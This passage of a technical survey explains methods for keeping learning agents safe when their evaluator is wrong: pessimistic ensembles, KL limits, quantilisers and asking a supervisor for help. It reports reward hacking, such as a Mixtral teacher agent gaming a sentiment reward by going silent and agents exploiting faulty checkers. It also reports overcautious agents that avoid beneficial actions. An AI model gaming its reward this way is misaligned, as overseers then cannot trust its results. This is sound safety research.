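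*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways of planning cautiously, including taking the worst case for each state separately or for the whole trajectory. These two methods can give very different scores. Suppose one candidate reward gives lava −10 and ice +10, and another gives the reverse. Taking the worst case for each square separately gives a route with one square of each a score of −20, even though the route totals 0 under both candidates. Taking the worst case for the whole trajectory gives 0.

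In a grid world called Lavaland, the cautious robot went around the lava, while a robot that took the reward literally drove through it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also built a version in which two sensors always agreed during training but later disagreed about some squares. The stated reward relied on one sensor, so the literal robot went to squares where only that sensor detected a target. The cautious robot chose a target that both sensors detected. The literal robot's mistake is the kind of failure that Michaud and colleagues found in their grid world, where a cue stopped indicating what mattered. The cautious robot avoids it because it still considers both explanations of the training data.

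But the method needs features that distinguish lava from grass, even if they are only raw sensor readings. It also needs a model of the training environment, and the exact calculation requires solving a planning problem for every reward Alice might have written. And it treats every unforeseen terrain like lava, so a robot that had never seen a footbridge would avoid even a safe one.

### Pessimism in training language models

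*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of pessimistic ensembles in training language models on human preferences. The researchers trained five small reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. In place of people, a larger reward model provided the preferences and scored the results. In some experiments, the researchers reversed 25% of the preferences to imitate human disagreement.

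"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" compares the average score of five reward models with two pessimistic scores: the lowest of the five, and the average minus a multiple of their variance. When a program picked the highest-scoring of up to 12,500 answers, true quality did not decline under either pessimistic score. It did decline under the plain average when some of the training preferences were reversed. Compared with single reward models, ensembles improved the final result by up to about 30% with clean preferences and up to about 75% with the partly reversed ones.

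The decline in quality was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Pessimism alone only reduced it, and preventing it also required a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. Without pessimism, the KL penalty needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

Subtracting the variance instead of the standard deviation makes the rule sensitive to the units of the score. Coste and colleagues' best multiplier for picking among answers was 0.5. With that multiplier, the five evaluators at the start of this section give the unfamiliar action 0.65 and the familiar one 0.60, so the unfamiliar action is still chosen. If all the scores were ten times as large, the unfamiliar action would get 2.0 and the familiar one 6.0, so the familiar action would be chosen instead. A designer therefore has to choose a multiplier that suits the scale of the scores.

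Their five reward models also came from a single pretrained model. Later that year, Eisenstein and colleagues found that the models in such ensembles are especially likely to share errors, and that those in more varied ensembles still share some.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, penalise unfamiliar text without relying on disagreement. Their reward model also learns to predict the next token in its own training data. Let $\rho(a \mid s)$ be the probability it gives to token $a$ after text $s$. The training target for the value of each token is

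$$\begin{cases} r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}[Q(s',a')] & \text{if } \rho(a \mid s) > 0 \\[4pt] \dfrac{r_{\min}}{1-\gamma} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A token that the data support gets the ordinary target. Any other token gets the value of receiving the worst possible reward forever, which is −10 if the worst reward is −1 and $\gamma = 0.9$. (A neural network rarely gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so a working version needs a cut-off.)

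To test whether support matters, Dai and colleagues collected answers from training runs and compared each with the starting model's answer to the same prompt. The reward model picked the better answer 75.9% of the time when the training-run answer was supported and 58.1% when it wasn't. Unfamiliarity may not explain the whole drop, because unsupported answers were more common later in training, when the policy had also had more time to find the reward model's mistakes.

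With three sizes of reward model, their method kept raising the score given by a larger model that stood in for people, while most of the alternatives eventually lowered it. The alternatives included a KL penalty and two pessimistic ensembles of four models. With their method, the policy could also move further from its starting point without losing quality than it could with a KL penalty. That suits exploration, because the agent is free to do anything the evaluator has the data to judge.

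The reward model still got about one in four supported comparisons wrong, though, so support doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. Dai and colleagues also warn that an unfamiliar prompt may have no supported answer. A hospital poses the same problem for an agent whose evaluator wasn't trained on hospitals. If every action there gets the same minimum value, the agent has no reason to call a nurse rather than unplug a machine. The low values would help only before the agent enters, by giving it a reason to stay out.

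### Pessimistic costs in practice

Guo and colleagues tested their cost rule on simulated robots that learn from recordings. Rewards are scaled so that 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest returns in the recordings, and a cost below 1 is within the limit. Their method stayed within the limit on all four tasks, with costs between 0 and 0.89 and rewards between 0.68 and 0.88. Simply imitating the recordings gave costs between 4.4 and 19. The paper's ablation studies vary the cost limit and the strength of imitation but not the multiplier $k$, so they don't show how much the pessimism contributed.

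CPQ, one of the methods used for comparison, treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe. On the task with a four-legged robot, it violated no safety constraints, but its reward was −1.01, far below that of the worst recorded run.

*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (Tao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) extends pessimism to unfamiliar states as well as unfamiliar actions. A generative model produces pairs of states and actions, and the system keeps those that look unsafe or unlike the recordings. Training then raises the estimated costs of these pairs and lowers their estimated rewards. Across nine tasks, the method's average cost was less than a tenth of the limit and its average reward was 0.72. Only two methods had higher average rewards (0.74 and 0.76), and both exceeded the cost limit on average.

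Tao and colleagues also varied how readily the system labels an action unsafe. The system calculates the worst cost in the steps that follow, with later costs counting for less, and flags the action if the result is above a cut-off. With a lower cut-off, it therefore also flags actions whose harm is further away.

| Cut-off | Running robot: reward | Running robot: cost | Circling car: reward | Circling car: cost |
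|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.21 | 2.66 | 1.03 | 2.40 |
| 0.75 | 0.89 | 1.22 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

For the running robot, lowering the setting from 0.50 to 0.10 removed the last 0.07 of cost but also all of the reward. The car lost much less reward, and its best setting was 0.75, which broke the limit for the running robot. So a designer can't reuse one task's level of caution for another.

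In both studies, the agents learned entirely from recorded data, and the environment had reported every cost correctly. The results show that pessimism can make up for missing experience, but not whether it can make up for an evaluator's errors in scoring what it observes.

### When caution does harm

A robot that stands still in a simulator only gets a low score, but when an agent faces ethical choices, doing nothing can itself be wrong. Suppose the familiar action in the first example, with scores around 0.60, is walking past a frozen pond, and the unfamiliar one, with scores from 0.2 to 1.1, is crawling onto the ice to reach a child. The rescue has the higher average score, but a pessimistic agent would walk past. Pessimistic scoring penalises uncertainty about an action without accounting for the harm of not taking it, so the agent tends to choose the actions its evaluator is least uncertain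 about, which often means doing nothing unusual.

Excess pessimism is also hard to correct, because an agent that underrates an action avoids it and never collects the evidence that would change its estimate.

Pessimism conflicts directly with exploration bonuses, too. Suppose the designer pays a bonus of $b$ times the same spread that the evaluator's score loses $k$ times. The total is

$$\bar r + b\,u - k\,u = \bar r - (k - b)\,u$$

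With $b = k$, the two cancel and the agent goes by the plain average. With $k = 1$ and $b = 0.8$, the unfamiliar action in the first example scores 0.63 and the familiar one just under 0.60, so the agent takes the unfamiliar one despite the penalty. This has the same effect as choosing a smaller multiplier for the penalty.

### Caution about ethics, curiosity about the task

The natural reply is to use two measures of uncertainty. The agent can be curious about how to do its task and pessimistic about whether its conduct is acceptable. In symbols, it chooses the action that maximises

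$$Q_{\text{task}}(s,a) + b\,u_{\text{task}}(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \bar c(s,a) + k\,u_{\text{cost}}(s,a) \le \tau$$

where $u_{\text{task}}$ measures novelty for the agent, $\bar c$ is the evaluators' average estimate of ethical cost, $u_{\text{cost}}$ is their disagreement and $\tau$ is the limit. Because the cost has a separate limit, no bonus can buy permission to exceed it.

Suppose a delivery robot can take its usual route, an untried route through offices like those in its evaluators' data, or an untried route through a hospital ward. Both multipliers are 1 and the limit is 0.10.

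| Route | Task value | Task novelty | Value with bonus | Average cost | Disagreement | Pessimistic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| New offices | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Hospital ward | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

The limit keeps the robot out of the ward, and curiosity then leads it through the new offices instead of along its usual route, as the designer wanted.

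The result depends on the evaluators' disagreement being accurate in both places. If they wrongly agree about the ward, with a spread of 0.02, its pessimistic cost falls to 0.07. The robot then takes the ward route because the bonus makes it the most attractive option. Without the bonus, it would have stayed on its usual route, and the evaluators' shared mistake would have done no harm. Curiosity therefore makes errors in the uncertainty estimate more harmful, because the agent keeps going to places where the limit is the only protection.

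The opposite error is for the evaluators to disagree about anything new, which stops exploration. If their spread for the offices is 0.06, the pessimistic cost there is 0.11 and the robot can take only its usual route. The separation works best when many things are new to the agent but familiar to the evaluator, which is most likely early in training or when the evaluator's data are broad.

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* comes closest to testing this reply. Its agents explored by sampling actions, optionally with an entropy bonus, while a pessimistic critic limited the risk. The agents failed less often than those trained by earlier methods and did about as well at their tasks. But they had no novelty bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, and they received an accurate signal from the environment for every failure. A fuller test would vary the size of the novelty bonus and the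 multiplier $k$ independently, use a learned moral evaluator for the cost, and count the real violations with an oracle.

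## Staying close to trusted behaviour and asking a supervisor for help

Pessimistic scoring only helps where a detector can tell that the evaluator is uncertain, and it can't detect an error that all the evaluators share. Another approach is to limit how far the agent can depart from a *trusted policy*, such as the behaviour of careful people. This doesn't require knowing where the evaluator is wrong. But a trusted policy may offer little guidance in a state nobody has been in before, so the agent may need to ask a supervisor.

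### Measuring departure from a trusted policy

KL divergence can measure how far an agent's policy $\pi$ is from a trusted policy $\tau$, just as it measures how far training moves a language model. For a single choice in state $s$, it is the average of $\log\big(\pi(a \mid s)/\tau(a \mid s)\big)$ over actions $a$ drawn from $\pi$.

The *total variation distance* is simpler. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of actions:

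$$D_{\text{TV}}(\pi, \tau) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \big|\pi(a \mid s) - \tau(a \mid s)\big|$$

Suppose the agent takes a harmful action 5% of the time and divides the other 95% among the remaining actions in the same proportions as the trusted policy.

| Trusted policy's probability of the harmful action | Total variation | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1 in a million | 0.05 | 0.49 |
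| 0 | 0.05 | Infinite |

Total variation barely distinguishes an action that trusted people sometimes take from one they would never take. KL divergence does distinguish them, because it depends on the ratio of the agent's probability of taking an action to the trusted probability, so any finite KL limit rules out an action with a trusted probability of zero. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) proved in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that under a total variation limit, the best policy raises the probability only of actions that the agent rates as optimal. If the evaluator overrates one of those actions, the agent may use all the deviation the limit allows to make that action more likely.

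*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that a KL limit keeps the probability of exploiting a faulty checker low only if that probability is also low under the reference policy. If the reference policy exploits the checker in a fifth of attempts, an agent with a KL limit of zero will do so just as often.

A limit on actions also doesn't directly restrict where the agent goes. Suppose the trusted policy goes through a one-way door once in 100 visits, and the agent always does. Going through the door adds $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats, to the agent's divergence from the trusted policy. If the agent then behaves as the trusted policy would in the new room, the divergence stops growing, even if the agent stays there permanently and the evaluator has no data about the room.

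Designers can limit the change in the visited-state distribution instead, but this may penalise useful discoveries as much as harmful ones. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* tested this in four grid worlds, with ten training runs in each. It compared a safe agent frozen after its initial training, an agent that had learned to exploit a faulty reward, and an oracle agent trained on the true reward, and looked for a penalty weight that would rank the oracle agent first. In two of the grid worlds, no KL penalty weight did so in any run. In the other two, the share of runs with a suitable weight ranged from none to all, depending on the grid world and on how the agents randomised their actions.

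For example, suppose the safe agent earns 10 points, the oracle agent earns 12 at a distance of 2 from the safe one, and the exploiting agent earns 20 at a distance of 3. The oracle agent beats the safe agent only if the penalty is below 1 point per unit of distance, but it beats the exploiting agent only if the penalty is above 8.

The usual KL penalty has a similar trade-off. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as the most common way to keep a reward model accurate during training, but notes that it also limits how much the policy can learn. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, the method must start with a reasonably good reference policy or reward. Otherwise, a tight limit keeps the agent performing poorly, and a loose one lets it exploit the reward's errors.

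### Quantilisation

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, proposed a stricter limit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes her proposal, the *quantiliser*, which ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by score and picks one at random from the top fraction. To approximate picking from the top 1%, a designer could draw 1,000 actions from the trusted policy, have the evaluator score them, and choose one of the best ten at random.

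Let $D(a)$ be the trusted probability of action $a$ and $q$ the fraction. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the property behind the method's guarantee, which is that the quantiliser's probability $Q_q(a)$ is never more than $D(a)/q$. If each action has a hidden cost $c(a)$ that is never negative, and trusted behaviour has an expected cost of $c$, then

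$$\sum_a Q_q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a) = \frac{c}{q}$$

With $c = 0.001$ and $q = 0.01$, the expected cost is at most 0.1. If a harmful act costs 1 and any other act costs 0, then trusted people commit a harmful act at most once in 1,000 choices, and the agent does so at most once in 10. The agent reaches that rate only if the evaluator ranks every harmful act in the top 1%. This limit holds however wrong the evaluator is, which makes it valuable in unfamiliar states.

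A limit on KL divergence constrains rare actions less tightly than a quantiliser does. The quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the trusted distribution, and it can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million action to at most one in 10,000. Another policy with the same divergence could take that action 38% of the time.

The bound gets much weaker over repeated choices. If the agent samples from the top half at each of 20 steps, a particular sequence of actions can become about a million ($2^{20}$) times as likely as under the trusted policy. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. The original bound holds if the agent chooses among complete plans instead, but this requires a trusted distribution over plans and an evaluator that can score them.

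*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises two further objections. It is unclear where trusted distributions come from. People may also be tempted to keep lowering $q$, because this seems to improve performance, but it also increases the risk, possibly until the system suddenly fails.

Hidden benefits also break the guarantee. Suppose half of the trusted actions have a hidden harm of 10 and the other half a hidden benefit of 10. The average harm is zero, so the bound $c/q$ is zero too. But if the evaluator scores the harmful half higher, a quantiliser with $q = 0.5$ does an average harm of 10. Carey proved that when hidden effects can be good or bad without limit, only exact imitation of the demonstrations has a guarantee.

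Carey also tested the method on three control tasks with faulty rewards. One task rewarded a simulated hopping robot for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximise that reward leaned forward and fell over. The quantilisers learned by imitating the highest-scoring human recordings. They did better on the true objective than the maximising agents in all three tasks, but only the hopping robot with $q = 0.01$, which imitated roughly the best 38 of 3,835 recordings, clearly beat imitation of the full set. Quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The theory assumes access to the trusted distribution itself, while the experiments used only samples from it and networks that copied them imperfectly.

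Quantilisers can also only choose actions that the trusted policy might take, so they can combine familiar behaviours in new ways but can't invent a safe action that the policy would never try.

### When the trusted policy is a learned imitation

Designers usually can't calculate how likely a careful person is to take each possible action, so they train a model to predict what people do and measure how far the agent departs from that model. Language-model training does this with a reference policy that began as a predictor of human text.

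The substitution weakens the limit, because the imitator can be close to the trusted policy by the measure used in training while the agent's KL divergence from that policy is infinite. Suppose trusted people never take some action, their imitator gives it a probability of 1%, and the agent copies the imitator exactly. The agent's divergence from the imitator is 0, and the people's divergence from the imitator, which training minimises, is only 0.01 nats. But the agent's divergence from the people is infinite.

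Cohen and colleagues proved that this problem is severe in situations without precedent. Their imitator considers every computable theory of how people behave. It gives a theory less initial weight the longer the program needed to express it, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. Let $\xi$ be this imitator, $E$ an event that has just happened for the first time, $U$ the agent's objective, and $h$ the history so far. $K(\cdot)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. For any value $v$ below the highest achievable, there is a policy $\pi$ that does better than $v$ and satisfies

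$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \xi) < d + K(U) + K(E) + K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big)$$

with the divergence in bits and added up over the rest of the agent's life. The constant $d$ is small and doesn't depend on the event, how long the agent runs or how much data the imitator has. In words, when something new and easy to describe happens, the agent can switch to almost perfect pursuit of its objective at a modest, one-time cost. This is true however safely the imitated people behaved.

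The proof pairs any theory of how people act with a second theory that makes the same predictions until $E$ happens and then predicts that people will pursue $U$ almost perfectly. Written as a program, the second theory is longer by $\Delta$ bits, where $\Delta$ is at most the right-hand side of the inequality. Its initial weight is therefore at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times that of the first. Because the two theories make identical predictions until $E$ happens, no amount of data before then changes that ratio. If $\Delta$ is 20, the imitator gives the switch a probability of at least about one in a million. Making the switch adds up to 20 bits, or 14 nats, to the agent's divergence from the imitator, and continuing to pursue $U$ adds almost nothing more.

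More training data helps very little. The imitator can rule out a switch at events that have already happened, but the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Exploration is likely to make the problem worse, because it brings about new events that the agent might otherwise not have encountered for a long time.

The theorem matters for safety only if pursuing the objective nearly perfectly is harmful, as it would be if the evaluator badly overrated some conduct, and if the agent is capable enough to find the policy. No real system is an ideal Bayesian imitator, since computing one exactly is impossible. Cohen and colleagues argue that a problem that affects ideal reasoning should worry people building ever more careful reasoners. Their argument is sensible, but we can't tell from it how large the problem is in today's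 networks.

They looked for the effect in a language model, Mixtral, by having it write a conversation between a teacher and a student. A trained agent chose the teacher's words, and the unmodified model wrote the student's. The reward was a small sentiment model's score, from 0 to 1, for how positive each student reply was. The unmodified model was also the reference policy, and the agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens. A fixed penalty per token had worked badly because the reward outweighed it once the agent found a high-scoring strategy, and a penalty large enough to prevent that stopped the agent from learning at all.

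With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, at 0.5. The first few silences used most of the nats. Further silence used few, because the language model gave a high probability to the pattern continuing. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it used the same strategy only part of the time. In comparisons of paired transcripts, GPT-3.5-turbo chose the unmodified model's teacher over the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

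Making the conversation longer with the same budget did not weaken the effect. Silence was about as common as in the shorter conversation when the budget was 10 nats, and more common when it was 20. A low average divergence per token can therefore hide a complete change of behaviour, so Cohen and colleagues advise designers to look at the total divergence.

A policy that was always silent like this could stay within 10 nats of real teachers only if about one real conversation in 22,000 went that way. Cohen and colleagues think this implausible, so the agent was probably further from human behaviour than from the model of it. But they kept only six training runs (three for each budget), after discarding one agent that had learned too little. The experiment also did not compare familiar situations with unprecedented ones. It shows that an agent can behave simply and repetitively with little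 divergence from a language model, which is one step of the argument, but it doesn't show that new events reduce that divergence.

### An imitator that leaves room for questions

Cohen and colleagues recommend a different reference policy, which gives each action its lowest probability under any plausible theory of the trusted person's behaviour. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks for help.

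Suppose the person can turn only left or right, and three theories of what they would do are plausible. In a familiar state, the probability of turning left is 68%, 70% or 72%, depending on the theory. The minimum is 68% for left and 28% for right, so the imitator asks for help the remaining 4% of the time. In an unfamiliar state, the probability of turning left is 20%, 50% or 90%. The minimums are then 20% for left and 10% for right, so the imitator asks for help 70% of the time.

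If the true theory is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would, so it gives zero probability to any action the person would never take. Any policy within a given KL distance of the imitator is then at least as close to the person, which is what the designer wanted.

The designer can make the true theory as likely as desired to stay on the list by including less probable theories, but a longer list means more requests for help. The probability of asking approaches zero over time because the sum of its cubes over all time is finite. If the probability fell as $1/\sqrt{t}$, this sum would still be finite, but the agent would ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps.

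No practical version of this imitator exists. An ensemble of models could replace the list of theories, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant theories. Eisenstein and colleagues' results support that reluctance, since the reward models in their ensembles shared errors even when they were pretrained differently.

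### Planning for the worst and deferring

An agent can also be pessimistic about how the world works. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that keeps a list of world-models, each with a probability. It takes the most probable models until their probabilities add up to at least $\beta$, such as 95%, and looks for the plan with the best worst case among them.

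Such an agent would avoid anything new and might never learn much, so it can defer to a supervisor (a "mentor" in the paper), who then chooses the action. At each step, the agent draws one world-model and one theory of the supervisor at random according to their probabilities. It calculates the value $X$ of letting that supervisor act in that world and compares it with the worst-case value $Y$ of its own best plan. It defers if

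$$X > Y + Z$$

where $Z$ is a random positive number. Values range from 0 to 1. If $Z$ is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2, then $X = 0.9$ and $Y = 0.3$ lead the agent to defer 30% of the time. With $X = 0.5$, it defers 10% of the time. If $Y$ is zero, meaning that every plan could go as badly as possible, it always defers.

Cohen and Hutter prove two main guarantees, assuming that the true world-model and the supervisor's true policy are among those the agent considers. One concerns performance: the agent's policy eventually earns at least as much reward as the supervisor's, while the probability of deferring falls to zero. The other is about safety. For any event $E$ that the agent's world-models are able to represent, the probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

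$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the weight the agent initially gives the true world-model $\mu$, and $c_E$ is smaller for more complicated events. Nobody has to define the event in advance or recognise it as harmful.

The proof resembles the one about imitators, but here the hypotheses that data can't rule out make the agent safer. For every event that has never happened, there is a world-model that matches the real world until the event and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. Until then, this model fits the data as well as the truth does. If $\beta$ is high enough to include this model, any plan that would cause the event has a worst case of zero, so the agent chooses a different plan or defers.

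The required pessimism can be extreme. With $w(\mu) = 0.01$ and $c_E = 0.001$, a 99% guarantee requires a $\beta$ of 0.9999999. A long period of supervised action beforehand would help by giving the true model more weight. The exact calculation is intractable in a complex world, and the performance guarantee does not limit how long the agent may take to match its supervisor.

The guarantee also treats good and bad novelties alike, so the agent probably won't be the first to poison anyone or to carry out a rescue. The protection ends once there is a precedent. If the supervisor has told a single lie, "telling a lie" is no longer unprecedented, though narrower events, such as lying to a patient, may still be.

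### Asking when a state is unlike earlier ones

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace the list of world-models with a measure of similarity between states. Their agent's aim is to avoid errors that nobody can repair. If $\mu(s,a)$ is the chance of getting through one step without such an error, the chance of getting through all $T$ steps is the product

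$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu(s_t, a_t)$$

A good average is not enough to keep an agent safe over many steps. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps safely. The agent never observes these probabilities and learns only by asking a supervisor, who shows it what to do in the current state.

To apply an answer to other states, the agent relies on *local generalisation*. If the supervisor's action in state $s$ is $m(s)$, then for any two states

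$$\big|\mu(s, m(s)) - \mu(s, m(s'))\big| \le L\,\lVert s - s' \rVert$$

Using the answer from another state $s'$ changes the risk by at most $L$ times the distance between the two states. If $L = 0.1$ and the distance is 0.02, the risk changes by at most 0.2 percentage points.

This assumption isn't sufficient. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the supervisor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, then in the worst case, an agent that asks for help on a shrinking share of its steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Their construction divides the states into many small sections, each with its own right action, so the agent learns nothing about the other sections from an answer in one. It therefore has to guess in most sections. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but there are so many that the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls towards zero, even though the supervisor would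 have been perfectly safe.

The problem becomes solvable if the supervisor's policy belongs to a known family that an agent could learn in an ordinary setting, where no mistake is fatal. The agent keeps a weighted collection of candidate policies, occasionally asks the supervisor for help at random, and gives less weight to candidates that disagree with the answers. At each step, a candidate proposes an action. The agent looks for the most similar state in which it asked for help and the supervisor took that action. If that state is too far from the current one, the agent asks for help again.

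The candidates keep the number of mistakes low, and the distance check ensures that each mistake adds little risk. Suppose $L$ is 1, the distance threshold is 0.001, and the agent departs from the supervisor's choice 20 times without asking. The total added risk is then at most $20 \times 0.001$, or 2%. Plaut and colleagues prove that, with the right settings, both the total added risk and the share of steps on which the agent asks go to zero as $T$ grows.

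Their first version of the method dealt only with avoiding disaster, not with how well the agent did otherwise. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extended it to agents that must also earn reward in a world where some actions have permanent effects. In their example, an agent must choose between two unmarked actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't learn which is which by trial and error because it gets only one trial.

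Many earlier guarantees would count an agent in a bad state as a success, because it does as well as anyone could from there. The 2025 paper compares separate runs of the agent and the supervisor from the same starting point, so the agent is also penalised for ending up in worse states. The paper proves that the agent's average shortfall per step relative to the supervisor goes to zero, as does the share of steps on which it asks for help. The agent starts with no knowledge of the environment, nobody resets it, and it may never see the same state twice.

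The number of requests is the main practical obstacle. A grid with spacing 0.1 has 100 cells in a square but 10 billion in a ten-dimensional cube, and a realistic description of a state has far more than ten dimensions. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the share of steps with a request shrinks as

$$T^{-1/(2n+2)}$$

for states with $n$ dimensions. After a million steps, that is 3% for one dimension, 53% for ten and 93% for 100. Getting the ten-dimensional figure down to 1% would take $10^{44}$ steps. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could improve the figures significantly.

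The method also relies on exact distances, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar states. Distance has to reflect what matters for the decision. In the 2025 paper's example, if the risk of cancer jumps when a spot on an X-ray is larger than 3 mm, a suitable description must place spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm far apart. The agent needs distances that agree with this description, but not the description itself. In ethics, getting glasses from one's own table and getting them from a blind guard would have to be far apart, even though "I get glasses" describes both. Telling such cases apart is much of what a moral evaluator has to learn.

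### Whether agents ask in time

A trained network has to detect when it needs help. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun, a platform game where the goal is to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right of the level during training but could be anywhere in the test, where the agent tended to jump over it and keep running right. When the agent asked for help, a second agent trained on the test levels chose its next action. The study ran each method on 1,000 levels.

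In the first tests, the agent asked for help when its action probabilities showed that it was unsure, according to one of five measures such as entropy. With each measure, it reached the coin more often than an agent that never asked, and no measure was clearly better than the others. But the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, where the coin had been in training, after it had already gone past the real coin. It rarely asked when it encountered the coin in the middle of a level.

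The uncertainty measures missed the problem because the agent had learned to run right, and a misplaced coin didn't make it any less sure of doing so. Trinh and colleagues then trained an anomaly detector on observations from the training levels. This worked better, especially when the detector used the agent's internal features instead of the raw image. Requests for help came throughout the level, but the team found no link between them and the appearance of the coin.

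For the same number of requests, asking for help at random clearly beat the methods based on action probabilities and did about as well as the anomaly detectors. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests worked because some came early enough for the second agent to steer towards the coin.

To find out whether better timing was possible, Trinh and colleagues trained two more policies on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. Both did far better than the other methods. The one that used the raw image asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The one that used the agent's internal features asked on 6.1% of steps when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it wasn't, mostly near ledges. Many coins were on ledges, so this was a good strategy for a policy that couldn't detect coins. The researchers conclude that the agent's features probably didn't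 represent the coin at all, since the agent had never needed to look for it.

CoinRun is a single game with one kind of agent and one kind of change, and missing a coin is harmless. When a mistake can't be undone, asking for help too late may be useless, and asking at random times helps only if a request happens to come early enough.

### Slow, costly and uninformed supervisors

The theoretical agents and the agent in CoinRun get answers immediately, but a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 150 metres while its supervisor takes five seconds to reply. An agent with a slow supervisor therefore needs a safe way to wait, or has to ask before it reaches the state where it needs the answer. Waiting is easy for a program about to send an email but not for a robot supporting a person's weight. In CoinRun, where some requests already came late, a delay would make the help arrive even later.

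Requests also take up people's time. Trinh and colleagues left this burden out of the agent's reward because it varies so much between applications, and compared methods at equal rates of asking. A designer who can quantify it could have the agent ask when the expected harm avoided is greater than the burden of the request. If a request counts as 1 unit of harm and a mistake as 1,000, asking is worthwhile whenever it lowers the chance of a mistake by more than 0.1 percentage points. The agent would need to estimate how likely a mistake is, and that estimate is least reliable in unfamiliar states.

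Even an agent that rarely asks for help can need many supervisors. An agent that takes ten actions per second and asks for help with 1% of them makes six requests a minute. If each request takes two minutes to answer, the agent keeps 12 supervisors fully occupied.

The most serious difficulty arises when the supervisor doesn't know the answer either. In CoinRun, the second agent had trained on the test levels, so they were never unfamiliar to it. Plaut and colleagues prove guarantees relative to the supervisor, so if the supervisor has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, the agent may have about the same chance. In the 2024 paper, they say that high-stakes applications should have a supervisor who is almost always safe, and that if no such person exists, it may be better to avoid the application.

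How much a supervisor can help depends on what they are asked to do. People often stay safe by keeping to situations they understand. Cohen and Hutter warn that a supervisor might not recognise that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if they would never have taken those actions themselves. A supervisor who takes over early can steer back towards familiar situations, but one who must approve or reject an agent's strange plan, or who takes over only after the agent has taken an irreversible step, no longer has that advantage.

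A wrong answer can also do damage beyond the state in which the supervisor gave it. Plaut and colleagues' agent may reuse it in every state within the distance threshold. For Cohen and Hutter's agent, a harmful act by the supervisor sets a precedent, which removes the protection against that kind of act. A supervisor therefore needs a way to answer "I don't know", which Dargasz's moral judge lacks, and the agent needs a safe response to that answer, such as going back the way it came while it still can. If it can't go back, it may have only the supervisor's best guess to act on, and the designer should think carefully before retraining the evaluator on that guess.

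## Collecting judgements on the states the agent reaches

A supervisor who takes over in an unfamiliar state handles that situation, but the evaluator learns nothing from it unless someone trains it on what happened. If the problem is missing data, the obvious remedy is to let the agent explore, have people judge what it did, and retrain the evaluator on their judgements.

### The loop

*Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Shu and colleagues, 2022) applies a version of this loop to simulated robots. The agent first practises with no task reward, aiming only to reach as wide a range of states as possible. Then, at regular intervals, a teacher compares pairs of short clips from the agent's stored experience. The reward models retrain on the teacher's answers and rescore all the stored experience, and the agent trains on the new scores.

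Rescoring stored actions lets the agent unlearn a habit without repeating it. Suppose the evaluator had given 0.8 to pushing a hospital bed out of the way, and people's answers lower that to −0.9. Every stored push now carries the new score, so the agent can learn from those instead of pushing another bed.

### Where the loop lags

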